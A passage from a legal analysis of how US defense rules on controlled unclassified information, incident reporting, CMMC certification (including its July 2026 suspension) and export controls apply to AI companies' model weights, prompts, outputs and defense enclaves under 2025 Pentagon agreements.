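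Congress barred lawsuits against designated and cleared contractors for complying with the reporting rules, unless they engage in willful misconduct. An AI developer that is neither designated nor cleared may have the same duty to report but lack this protection. The protection concerns the act of reporting, so it would not necessarily stop customers from suing over the break-in itself.

The department estimated in 2016 that a contractor that filed five reports a year and joined the voluntary program would spend $1,045 annually. The Covington lawyers objected that the estimate left out the significant expense of responding to an incident and preserving evidence, which commercial companies usually can't bill to the government. Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 awards are for fixed amounts, the two companies would probably have to pay these costs themselves unless they negotiated otherwise.

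A company that operates a covered system can also apply to join the department's voluntary threat-sharing program, which provides classified and unclassified warnings about attackers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DoD's DIB CS Program* requires the company to sign a standard agreement first. Without special permission, the company may use the government's information only on US-based systems that are covered or support critical services, and share it only with employees who are US citizens and need it. This could exclude some of an AI company's security staff. The company also cannot build the information into its products, which seems to rule out using it to train a commercial model.

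## Which of an AI company's assets count as controlled information

When an intruder copies a file from an AI company, the company's duties to the Defense Department usually depend on whether the file counts as covered defense information. Under the definitions in force at the time of the 2025 awards, it counts only if it meets two conditions:

- **Legal control.** A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires controls on the information, or permits agencies to control it.
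- **A link to the work.** The information came from the department for the work, or the company collected, developed, received, used or stored it in performing the agreement.

A defense dataset usually meets both conditions. A general-purpose model that a company trained with its own money is probably not subject to legal control, however valuable it is. A model that the company adapts for the department falls between these two cases.

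The test determines what a company must report and, if it accepted a safeguarding clause like the one in DFARS, which systems it must secure.

### Private information in a company's own systems

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a law can indirectly permit control of information, for instance by exempting it from mandatory release. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, so an agency that holds a company's trade secrets can generally treat them as controlled unclassified information (CUI).

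Without a further limit, controlled unclassified information (CUI) could include almost everything an AI company keeps secret. According to a 2024 article in the trade journal The Government Contractor, CUI excludes information that a private body "possesses and maintains in its own systems," unless the information came from an agency or was created or held for one.

Whether a file is CUI can depend on who holds it and why. If an AI company sends the department a copy of a confidential description of its data center during a sales pitch, the department's copy may be CUI, but the company's original, written for its own engineers, is not.

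The word "for" in the exclusion is hard to interpret. The same regulation defines the related phrase "on behalf of an agency" narrowly: the company must be handling federal information, and doing so must not be "incidental to providing a service or product to the Government." A company that stores the department's maintenance records at the department's request probably meets this definition, but one that keeps model weights so it can sell access to millions of customers probably doesn't, even if the department is one of those customers.

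### What comes from the department

Defense datasets and briefings are the easiest assets to categorize. For example, the marked maintenance questions that the department sends for testing are covered defense information.

Unmarked information can still be controlled, because the definition also includes information that the company "received" in support of the work. If an officer emails an engineer a restricted repair manual and forgets the label, the manual can still count. Under the regulation, labeling ordinary information as CUI is a form of misuse, so the label doesn't make the information legally controlled.

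A company may struggle to tell which of its files the department considers controlled. *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule Implementing Contractor Requirements* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, National Law Review, 2025) explains that under the defense certification rule, the department only notifies contractors that controlled unclassified information (CUI) is present. A proposed government-wide rule would make agencies list the specific CUI in a solicitation, which would let contractors challenge errors directly.

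Military users' prompts come from the department too, but whether they are legally controlled depends on their content. A prompt with a paragraph pasted from the restricted repair manual is controlled, while a request to shorten a press release isn't. Nobody marks individual prompts, so the company can't sort them by label. It has to treat all of them as controlled or rely on the department to keep CUI out of the service.

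A model's outputs can also be controlled information. The CUI regulation defines "re-use" as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing controlled information in a new document. A model's summary of the repair manual is re-use, and so are an engineer's notes from a controlled briefing. An answer drawn from the model's general knowledge normally isn't.

*Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, takes a broader view. It warns that if a company trains a model on CUI, the model's outputs may themselves be CUI, and that the lack of official guidance doesn't remove the obligation. This is persuasive for outputs that reveal controlled material, but it would go too far if it covered every output. A model trained on aircraft repair manuals reveals nothing about aircraft when it writes a birthday message. Still, a company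 often can't tell which outputs reveal controlled material, so it may have to treat them all as controlled.

### What the company produces during the work

If the company tests its model on the department's maintenance questions and finds that the model regularly misses a certain kind of engine fault, the results probably count as controlled information. The company developed them in performing the agreement, they concern military equipment, and the department would probably restrict their circulation. The model's score on a public benchmark doesn't count, even if the company gives it to the department.

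It is less clear whether the forecasts of future models' risks that the 2025 agreements call for count as controlled information. A company that writes such a forecast for the department can't rely on the exclusion for private information, which doesn't cover information created for an agency. But the forecast also needs a legal basis for control, which trade secret protection might provide.

A company's security plan for its whole network is its own business document, so the exclusion applies to it. A list of weaknesses in the server that holds defense data, prepared at the department's request, is more likely to count as CUI, because the government's CUI registry includes information about vulnerabilities in information systems. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cyber incident report is treated as created for the department, which links it to the work but doesn't by itself establish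 legal control.

General training code and methods are outside the definition. The regulation lists source code as an example of technical information, but the examples only show what kinds of material can qualify. If engineers working under the agreement write a program to plan ammunition deliveries, its code has a military application and a clear link to the work, so it would count if its release were restricted.

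A discovery made during defense work is a harder case. Suppose the engineers who adapt a model for the department find a cheaper way to train any model. They developed the method while performing the agreement, but it has no particular military application. Unless another law controls the method, the company can probably use it everywhere.

### Models adapted for defense work

A model fine-tuned on defense data can memorize passages of that data in its weights. If someone with the weights can get the model to repeat controlled text, copying the weights also copies the text. The reporting regulation's definition of information includes representations of knowledge in numerical form, so a weights file isn't excluded just because it contains only numbers.

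Weights fine-tuned on controlled data are probably covered defense information. The case is weaker if the model has learned only a general skill, such as how to read the abbreviations in a maintenance log, and cannot reproduce the logs. But the company would have trouble proving that nobody could extract the logs from the model.

A model can also qualify without any controlled training data. Suppose the department asks a company for a model that recognizes armored vehicles, and the company trains it on public photographs. The company developed the weights for the work, and they have an obvious military application, so they qualify if anything restricts their release. The Bradley lawyers point out that integrating AI into a weapon, or training it on controlled technical data, may bring it under the separate export rules for arms. The public can't apply the test to the OpenAI Mission Models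 in the February 2026 amendment, because the government redacted their description.

Engineers can limit how much of a model becomes controlled. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learned in a small additional file, called an adapter. The adapter may be covered defense information while the original weights are not. If the engineers merge the two, the whole merged file may be covered. They can also skip training and have the model look up defense documents when it answers a question, which leaves the weights unchanged.

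### The argument over general-purpose weights

The Pentagon could reasonably argue that the rules cover general-purpose model weights. *204.7301 Definitions* in the DFARS counts both computer software and data sets as technical information, whether or not the contract contains the standard clause on data rights. Weights are surely one or the other. They also have military applications, since the department pays for models to help with intelligence and warfighting.

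The lawyer's strongest point would be that the company uses the weights to perform the agreement, because it runs them to answer every question a military user asks. The definition includes the word "used" and makes no exception for information that a company created earlier or for other customers. When the department finalized its procurement rule in 2016, it also declined to exclude information that a contractor never delivers.

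To show that a model's weights are legally controlled, a lawyer could cite the distribution statements that the Defense Department puts on technical documents. The accepted reasons for restricting a document include protecting critical technology and protecting a company's proprietary information. If the weights circulated inside the department, an official could easily justify restricting them on either ground.

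The company would first dispute that last step. The department's criteria guide how officials handle documents they produce or receive. A weights file that has never left the company isn't such a document, and the company's own decision to keep it secret is not a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Using the weights for defense work connects them to that work, but it can't also create a legal requirement to control them.

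The company could then cite the exclusion for private information, because it trained the model before the agreement, with its own money, for customers in general, and keeps the weights on its own systems. The Pentagon lawyer might answer that the exclusion doesn't apply to controlled technical information, because the definition of covered defense information mentions it separately from "other information" in the CUI registry. But the word "other" suggests that controlled technical information is itself a kind of CUI, and the registry does list it as a category.

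Treating everything useful to the military as having a "military application" would also be too broad, because spreadsheets, maps and weather forecasts would all qualify. If general-purpose weights were covered, every server that ran the commercial model would become a covered system as soon as the department started using the model under the agreement. The department probably didn't mean to regulate a company's entire consumer service without saying so.

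The case against treating the weights as controlled information is stronger, because the case for it includes no rule that controls them while the company holds them. The wording is still somewhat ambiguous, but an agreement could settle the question by naming the weights as protected information or by excluding them.

| Asset | Result | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose weights trained with private money | Probably don't count | No legal control while the company holds them for its own business | Fairly high; lower for the largest models before November 19, 2026 |
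| Weights fine-tuned on controlled defense data | Probably count | The company made them for the work, and they may reveal the data | Moderate |
| Weights built for defense use from public data | Count if export rules or another authority restrict their release | The link to the work is clear, but legal control may be missing | Low |
| General source code and training methods | Don't count | Private information that the company created for itself | High |
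| Code written for a military task under the agreement | Counts if its release is subject to restrictions | Source code can be controlled technical information | Moderate |
| Defense datasets and briefings | Count if they contain CUI | They came from the department for the work | High |
| Military users' prompts | Depends on their content | Users may paste in CUI without marking it | High |
| Outputs for military users | Count if they restate or reveal CUI | Paraphrasing doesn't remove controls | Moderate |
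| Results of defense evaluations | Probably count | They show how a system performs on military tasks | Moderate |
| Results of general evaluations | Don't count | The company measured them for its own purposes | High |
| Company-wide security documents | Don't count | Private information in the company's own systems | Fairly high |
| Security documents prepared for the department | May count | They may describe weaknesses in systems that hold defense data | Low |

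The date in the first row comes from an export control on model weights that remained in the regulations long after the government no longer planned to enforce it.

### Who has rights in the weights

The Defense Department's standard data-rights clauses determine what the government may do with technical material from a contractor. They don't apply automatically to the 2025 agreements, but both sides know them and may negotiate with them in mind.

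The clauses divide technical material into computer software and technical data. Software includes programs, source code and related material that would let someone recreate a program, but not databases. Technical data is recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. Weights don't fit well in either category. They are not instructions in the ordinary sense, because a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic, but that program can't answer questions without them. The Bradley lawyers write in the National Law Review that the two categories apply to weights "with difficulty — and sometimes not at all."

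Whether weights are labeled software or technical data doesn't affect whether they are covered defense information, because technical information includes both. The label can affect the government's license. Under the standard clauses for noncommercial items, if a company paid for all of the development, the government gets "restricted rights" in software and "limited rights" in technical data. Both keep the government from freely passing the material to the company's competitors. If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights. If both paid, the government normally gets rights to use the material for government purposes, including by giving it to other contractors, and these rights become unlimited after five years unless the parties agree otherwise. Commercial software normally comes with the license that other customers get.

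Mixed funding is particularly risky for AI companies. Suppose a company spends $500 million training a model and the department then pays $2 million to fine-tune it. The Bradley lawyers warn that the government might claim broad rights because it paid for part of the work, even if the company spent far more on the original model. The government might also argue that the company developed the fine-tuned weights under the agreement, although the underlying model was entirely commercial.

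The company's best protection is to keep the two investments separate. Under the standard rules, rights in each reasonably separable part depend on who paid for it. An adapter is such a part, so the government's money would affect rights in the adapter but not in the original weights. When fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model, the $2 million contribution is much harder to separate from the $500 million one. A company can reduce the risk by listing the original model as its own property before the work begins.

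The department has reasons to ask for more than access. In August 2025, just after the AI awards, it published guidance on intellectual property in AI programs, according to Business Law Today. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original developer because of its past experience with weapons. In 2006, government auditors found that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed to maintain several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. The missing rights limited the services' freedom to change their maintenance plans.

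A license alone doesn't turn a company's private weights into controlled information, but delivering them to the department can create a controlled copy. The department would need the weights, and perhaps some training code, to upgrade a model without its developer. Once it held a copy, the exclusion for information in a company's own systems would no longer apply to that copy, and the department could treat it as CUI to protect the company's trade secrets. The company's own copy would keep its earlier status. Government funding can also help show that the company created a fine-tuned version for the department.

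### Export controls on weights

Export controls require companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States when a company gives a foreign employee access to controlled technology. The CUI registry includes export-controlled information, so an export rule covering general-purpose weights could provide the legal control they otherwise lack.

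Such a rule existed on paper when the department made the 2025 awards. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It created an entry in the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training.

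The rule also nearly set a security standard for weights. A company headquartered in an approved country could keep controlled weights in many places abroad without a license, but only in facilities that met specified security guidelines.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department told the auditors that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, though news accounts often describe the 2025 announcement as the rule's end.

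The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau noted that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

For about 18 months, a regulation required a license to export the weights of the largest closed models. This gave the Pentagon lawyer a better argument than the general definitions provide. If a company used such weights for defense work, the lawyer could argue that the weights were both legally controlled and linked to that work.

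Even so, the argument probably fails. An export rule restricts where a company may send its weights, but it doesn't mean the company created or holds them for an agency, so the exclusion for private information still applies. Protecting export-controlled information for a defense project also creates no duty to protect it elsewhere, so the argument would cover at most the copy of the weights that serves the department. The argument would also depend on whether a control that officials had promised not to enforce still counted as a requirement.

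The threshold would have excluded many models anyway. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more.

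The government later imposed export controls directly on two of those models. On June 12, 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to a foreign person. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specified transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters for chip exports to China and doesn't publish them. Before Anthropic received the letter, no export restrictions applied to access to the two models.

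Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the power to require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the release.

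The letter probably made the two models' weights export-controlled information from June 12 until the government withdrew it on June 30. It referred to models rather than weights, which Mayer Brown considers new. But sending a complete model to another country requires sending its weights, so a license requirement for the model would have little effect if the weights could leave freely. The letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A second letter, on June 26, exempted them for Mythos 5.

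The legal basis was open to challenge. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown found that the letter did not identify that item. The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export, although the bureau had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. This second objection matters less for weights, because a customer who only sends questions to a model never receives its weights. A court could therefore reject the control on remote access and still uphold one on copying the model abroad.

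An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the required interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

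By then the government had lifted its export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that the models no longer needed a license. According to DW, the government did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

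Even during those 18 days, the weights were probably not covered defense information, because they had no link to the work unless the Defense Department was using the models under the 2025 agreement. The department had banned Anthropic's services in March. A court blocked its measures against the company later that month, but there is no public sign that the department was using either model under the agreement in June.

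The episode shows how quickly a model's legal status can change. A company might classify its weights as ordinary private information and receive a letter the next day that makes them export-controlled, and outsiders might never learn of it. If the department were using those weights at the time, the company would have to apply the test again.

### Keeping defense work on a separate system

An AI company can avoid most of these arguments by doing its defense work on a separate system, often called an enclave. The rules don't apply to a training cluster that never handles covered defense information, even if the company has a large defense business.

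The company might set up an enclave, a group of separate servers with their own storage, user accounts and network. It would copy its general-purpose weights into the enclave and keep the department's data only there. Military users would send their prompts to the enclave, and engineers would run the defense evaluations and any fine-tuning inside it. The original weights, the training code and the consumer service would stay on the company's other systems.

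The enclave's security protects only the copy of the weights inside it, not the original, which may contain exactly the same numbers. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model can attack the original instead. Keeping the enclave separate holds down the company's costs and protects the department's data, but it does very little to stop the theft of a general-purpose model.

But weights gain protection as a side effect when they share a system with controlled data. If an engineer copies the maintenance questions to the main training cluster for a quick test, the cluster becomes a covered system, and the DFARS clause would require the company to meet the federal standard's 110 requirements there.

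The weights' value arguably also raises the level of security required on a shared system, because *204.7301 Definitions* defines "adequate security" as measures that match the likelihood and consequences of losing "information," without limiting this to covered defense information. A company would probably reject that reading, because the clause is meant to protect defense information and the federal standard is the only concrete minimum it sets.

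A company has an incentive to keep a small enclave for controlled information separate from its main research cluster, because security controls that are tolerable in the enclave could slow down researchers who constantly move code and models around the cluster. The Hunton lawyers also worry that a rule based on systems leads companies to secure too much. They found it unclear whether CUI from another agency, unrelated to defense work, could bring a shared system under the certification rule.

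An enclave requires more than separate servers. AI companies commonly record prompts and outputs to detect misuse or fix faults. If those records flow from the enclave to a company-wide monitoring system, that system may store covered defense information. Backups can cause the same problem, and so can an engineer who pastes a military user's failed prompt into the company's ordinary bug tracker. The Bradley lawyers advise companies that if the enclave runs in a commercial cloud, the certification assessment may cover the cloud environment and the computers that connect to it.

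A company might want to take military users' corrections out of the enclave to improve its next commercial model, but they may contain or reveal CUI. Fine-tuned weights may too, and moving them to the main cluster for further training could turn that cluster into a covered system. According to the Bradley lawyers, government-wide purchasing guidance also bars vendors from using nonpublic government data to train models for purposes outside the contract. They say it applies to contracts awarded or renewed after October 1, 2025, and the four original awards were made before then.

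## Cybersecurity certification from November 2025 to its suspension in July 2026

A company that accepts the DFARS safeguarding clause promises to meet the federal standard for protecting CUI. The Defense Department had long doubted that contractors kept that promise (Crusius, 2024, *15 Key Takeaways from the Final CMMC Program Rule Issued by DOD*). It created its certification program, CMMC, to make contractors show that they met the standard before they won contracts.

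The Defense Department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) created the levels and the system of assessments, in part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A second rule, a DFARS rule of September 2025, put them into procurement contracts from November 10, 2025, about four months after the last of the AI awards. In July 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments, the part of the program that most distinguished it from taking a contractor's word.

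### Three levels

The level a contract requires depends mainly on the information that the contractor's systems will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses the system | Position after July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The company, every three years | In force |
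| Level 2 (outside) | CUI for which the department wants an independent check | The same 110 | A private assessment organization, every three years | Suspended |
| Level 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

Federal contract information is broader than CUI. It includes any nonpublic information that the government provides, or a contractor generates, under a contract for a product or service, except simple transactional details such as those needed for payment. An unpublished schedule for testing a prototype would qualify. An AI company could hardly perform a procurement contract without holding such information, so Level 1 would be difficult to avoid.

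The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*, the department decides contract by contract whether they apply.

A CMMC result applies only to the system assessed, not to the whole company. The Defense Department's database gives each assessment a ten-character identifier, and a bidder must list the identifier for every system that will handle the protected information. Under the September 2025 rule, the department's contracting officers may not make an award if any of those systems lacks a current result at the required level. An AI company could therefore have a Level 2 result for a small defense enclave and none for the cluster on which it trains its models.

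A company starts a Level 2 assessment with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how serious the gap is, so the score can fall far below zero. A company with at least 88 points and only certain minor gaps can get a conditional status and win the contract. It then has 180 days to fix the gaps. Level 1 has no conditional status.

At all levels, a senior company official must also affirm every year that the system still meets the requirements. The affirmation matters because an assessment can be nearly three years old, and the company may have rebuilt much of its computing infrastructure since.

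The proposed rule would have required contractors to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about any "lapses in information security." Respondents complained that the term was unclear. The department dropped the requirement, so CMMC added no new incident report. One reason was that the existing duty to report cyber incidents already gave the department enough notice.

The department planned to introduce the program in four phases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) gives the dates of the later ones:

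- Phase 1, from November 10, 2025, brought in self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.
- Phase 2, from November 10, 2026, would have added outside assessments at Level 2 for some contracts.
- Phase 3, from November 10, 2027, would have added Level 3.
- Phase 4, from November 10, 2028, would have applied one of the levels to all contracts in the program's scope.

For the first three years, before the last phase, the September 2025 rule put the clause into a contract only if program managers decided that the contract needed a CMMC requirement.

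### Two of the 110 requirements on a training cluster

Two requirements of NIST SP 800-171 show what an AI company would have to do on a training cluster that holds the department's maintenance questions.

The first requires anyone who logs in over a network to use multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key. Administrators must use it even when they log in directly at the machine. The company would need to enforce this for every researcher with an account on the cluster, including those who have never seen the maintenance questions. It would have made it much harder for the intruder in the earlier example to get in with only an engineer's stolen password.

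A company that requires multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote staff loses three points, and one that doesn't use it at all loses five. Either gap rules out conditional status, so the company would have to fix it before winning the contract.

The second requirement is that a company relying on encryption to keep CUI confidential must use a cryptographic module that has passed a government validation program. A strong commercial product without that validation doesn't qualify. The company would have to check the software that encrypts its storage, backups and connections to other sites. It might not have to encrypt traffic between chips in a locked data center, because the standard accepts physical safeguards as an alternative for data in transit.

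Multifactor authentication guards the whole cluster, so it protects the model weights as well as the maintenance questions. But the encryption requirement applies only to CUI, so the company could encrypt the questions, leave an ordinary commercial model's weights unencrypted on the same cluster, and still get the full score for encryption.

### Why certification does not automatically reach the AI agreements

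Like the other DFARS clauses, the CMMC clause applies to a company under an other transaction agreement only if the parties include it. The program's own regulation, part 170, is separate from DFARS, but it describes its scope in terms of solicitations and contracts. The incident-reporting regulation expressly names other transactions, so the department had wording it could have used to extend certification to them.

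The Defense Department also signed the original AI agreements before the CMMC clause took effect, and even a procurement contract from that summer wouldn't have acquired the clause automatically. In its replies to comments, the department said that its officers could add the clause to existing contracts "bilaterally", or with the contractor's consent. The department and an AI company could likewise have added a CMMC term in one of their 2026 amendments, and the heavy redactions make it impossible to rule this out.

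Certification could still matter if a prototype led to a procurement contract for production. The contracting officer would then have to check the company's assessment results before the award, and a company that had never assessed its systems could delay its own contract.

Even then, the company might claim the exemption for off-the-shelf products. CMMC doesn't apply to awards exclusively for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which the government's purchasing rules define as items that companies sell in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offer to the government unmodified. When several respondents asked how far the exemption went and whether it covered any company that sells generally on that market, the department pointed them to the definition. The exemption depends on the item and the award, regardless of what else the company sells.

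An AI company would have two problems with the exemption. The definition covers an "item of supply," but access to a model over the internet might count as a service instead. The award must also be exclusively for such items. If the department bought 10,000 ordinary subscriptions and some custom fine-tuning under one contract, the fine-tuning would probably disqualify the whole award from the exemption.

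The department told respondents that a subcontractor needs no assessment if it doesn't handle the protected information on its own systems. A data-labeling firm whose staff log in to the AI company's enclave and keep nothing on their own machines could therefore avoid CMMC altogether.

### What the department suspended in July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2, less than four months before it was due to begin. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that the memorandum, signed by Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies, also halted Phases 3 and 4. The suspension stopped the planned Level 3 requirements and the planned requirement for outside assessments at Level 2.

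Phase 1 continued, and *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that procuring offices still had to require self-assessments when they expected a contractor to handle federal contract information or CUI. The instruction from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War is a little looser, since it "permits" offices to require them. The safeguarding and reporting duties in the DFARS clause didn't change.

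Some contracts already required an outside assessment. Under the instruction, contracting officers were to remove that requirement before they next extended the contract, or in the next routine modification, and it stayed in the contract until they did. An other transaction agreement with a similar term would also need an amendment, because a change to the procurement rules doesn't change the terms of agreements outside them.

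One of the department's two main reasons was cost. In the Defense Department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies says that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and driving them away from defense work. Cost matters little to the four AI developers, which can afford an assessment, but the department also wanted to lower barriers for "nontraditional" companies, which include all four.

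The other reason was a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). If a tenth of the 80,000 contractors that might handle covered defense information had needed an outside assessment, each organization would have had to do about 87. In March 2026, four months before the suspension, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* urged the department to address outside factors that could impede the program. CSIS reports that the auditors saw no proof that the workforce could meet demand.

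Davies later made a more basic criticism, telling a conference in September that compliance is only a "point-in-time check" and doesn't amount to security, which has to keep pace with the threat (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies mentioned frontier AI models as one reason attacks were becoming faster and larger. The criticism fits AI companies well, because they change their clusters constantly and a three-year-old assessment may describe machines they no longer use. But it supports more frequent checks, and the suspension removed a check without replacing it.

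### Objections to the suspension

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, objected that this was the wrong time to relax. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) wanted to improve the program without loosening the standard. The suspension did not change the standard itself, but the standard may be looser in practice when nobody outside the company checks compliance.

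There is some evidence for that worry. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August 2026 that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high, but that the contractors themselves doubted them. The assessment organizations, which lose business from the suspension, asked how the department would now prove that its suppliers follow federal policy. Davies conceded that the department still had to resolve this. In the meantime, it planned to rely on self-assessments and some assessments by government staff.

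Critics also disputed the cost argument. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of Federal News Network reporting, says contractors consulted by the department often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the price of outside assessments. Apart from those assessments, most of the costs come from meeting NIST SP 800-171, which the suspension left in place, so a small company that struggles to afford the safeguards gets limited relief. The shortage of assessors is a better argument for a delay, but it would support a slower schedule just as well as a full suspension.

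Lawyers also raised a procedural objection. The department had created CMMC through formal rules, with public comment, but suspended part of it by memorandum. An article in Lawfare argues that this changed the substance of a binding rule, for which the Administrative Procedure Act requires another round of notice and comment. By this argument, the memoranda could suspend the rule only if they were rules themselves, and the department had skipped the required process for making rules. The department's best answer is probably that the September 2025 rule gave its program managers discretion over CMMC requirements during the first three years. The article addresses this kind of answer by distinguishing between using discretion case by case and refusing to use it at all.

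### The review and the position in December 2026

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program, which put the deadline at about September 11. On September 9, staff were still reading more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. Respondents chose to write in, so their views may not represent those of contractors in general.

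In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short-term and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the short-term steps include more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. The medium-term steps include giving credit for work done under other security frameworks and moving to a newer revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

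The department had not approved any of these options by October 30 and had given no public sign of a decision by early December, so Phase 1 remained in force and the later phases stayed suspended. Without a decision, it is also unclear what kind of program would receive the AI security framework that Congress wants added to CMMC.

Better guidance on scope would probably help AI companies most. They can afford an assessor, but nobody has told them whether a model fine-tuned on maintenance records counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Credit for meeting other security frameworks could also save work for companies that already undergo security audits for commercial customers.

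The department may not be able to abolish outside assessments with another memorandum. According to a law firm's analysis, *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review To Assess Future*, abolishing them should technically require a new rule, and the defense policy law for fiscal year 2020 still envisages some role for outside certifiers. The analysis suggests that the department might keep outside assessments only for large, traditional defense contractors. An AI developer could then assess itself even if it were among the richest companies in the defense market, because it is not a traditional contractor.

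### When a false statement about security becomes a false claim

With outside assessments suspended, the main deterrent to an inflated score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't escape liability by not looking closely at its own systems. The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay.

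McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes how a contractor can get into trouble by entering an inaccurate score in the department's database or by holding a contract with cybersecurity requirements that its systems don't meet. Neither depends on an outside assessment.

The defense contractor MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million to settle such a case in 2025. In January 2021, it had reported to the department a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSE didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The case was started by a whistleblower. Under the Act, whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

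Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* concludes that a false certification creates liability even without a breach. It also mentions Georgia Tech Research Corporation's $875,000 settlement of a case in which the government alleged that a score of 98 described a fictitious campus-wide system, not the laboratory that did the defense work. An AI company would take a similar risk if it assessed a well-protected enclave while its engineers handled defense data on the main cluster.

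Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* argues that the suspension could increase contractors' risk under the False Claims Act. An outside assessor might have caught a mistake before the company relied on it to win a contract. Now the company's own official affirms the result, and a government investigator may be the first outsider to examine it.

The Act covers other transactions too, but an AI developer that accepted no security standard and submitted no score has made no security commitment that it could violate. If a developer agreed to meet NIST SP 800-171 and knowingly fell short, the sums at stake might still be modest. Three times the roughly $2 million the department initially committed to OpenAI is about $6 million, before penalties. Losing later defense work would probably hurt a company of that size more.

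Outsiders have little chance of checking a developer's score. According to Regulatory Oversight, a legal publication, contractors can see only their own results in the department's database, and even a prime contractor has to ask its subcontractors for theirs. The public depends on what a company chooses to announce. An announcement of "CMMC Level 2" would need to name the system and say who assessed it, because the same words could describe a self-assessed enclave with a few servers or an independently assessed network that includes the training cluster.

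## The December 2025 law that names model weights

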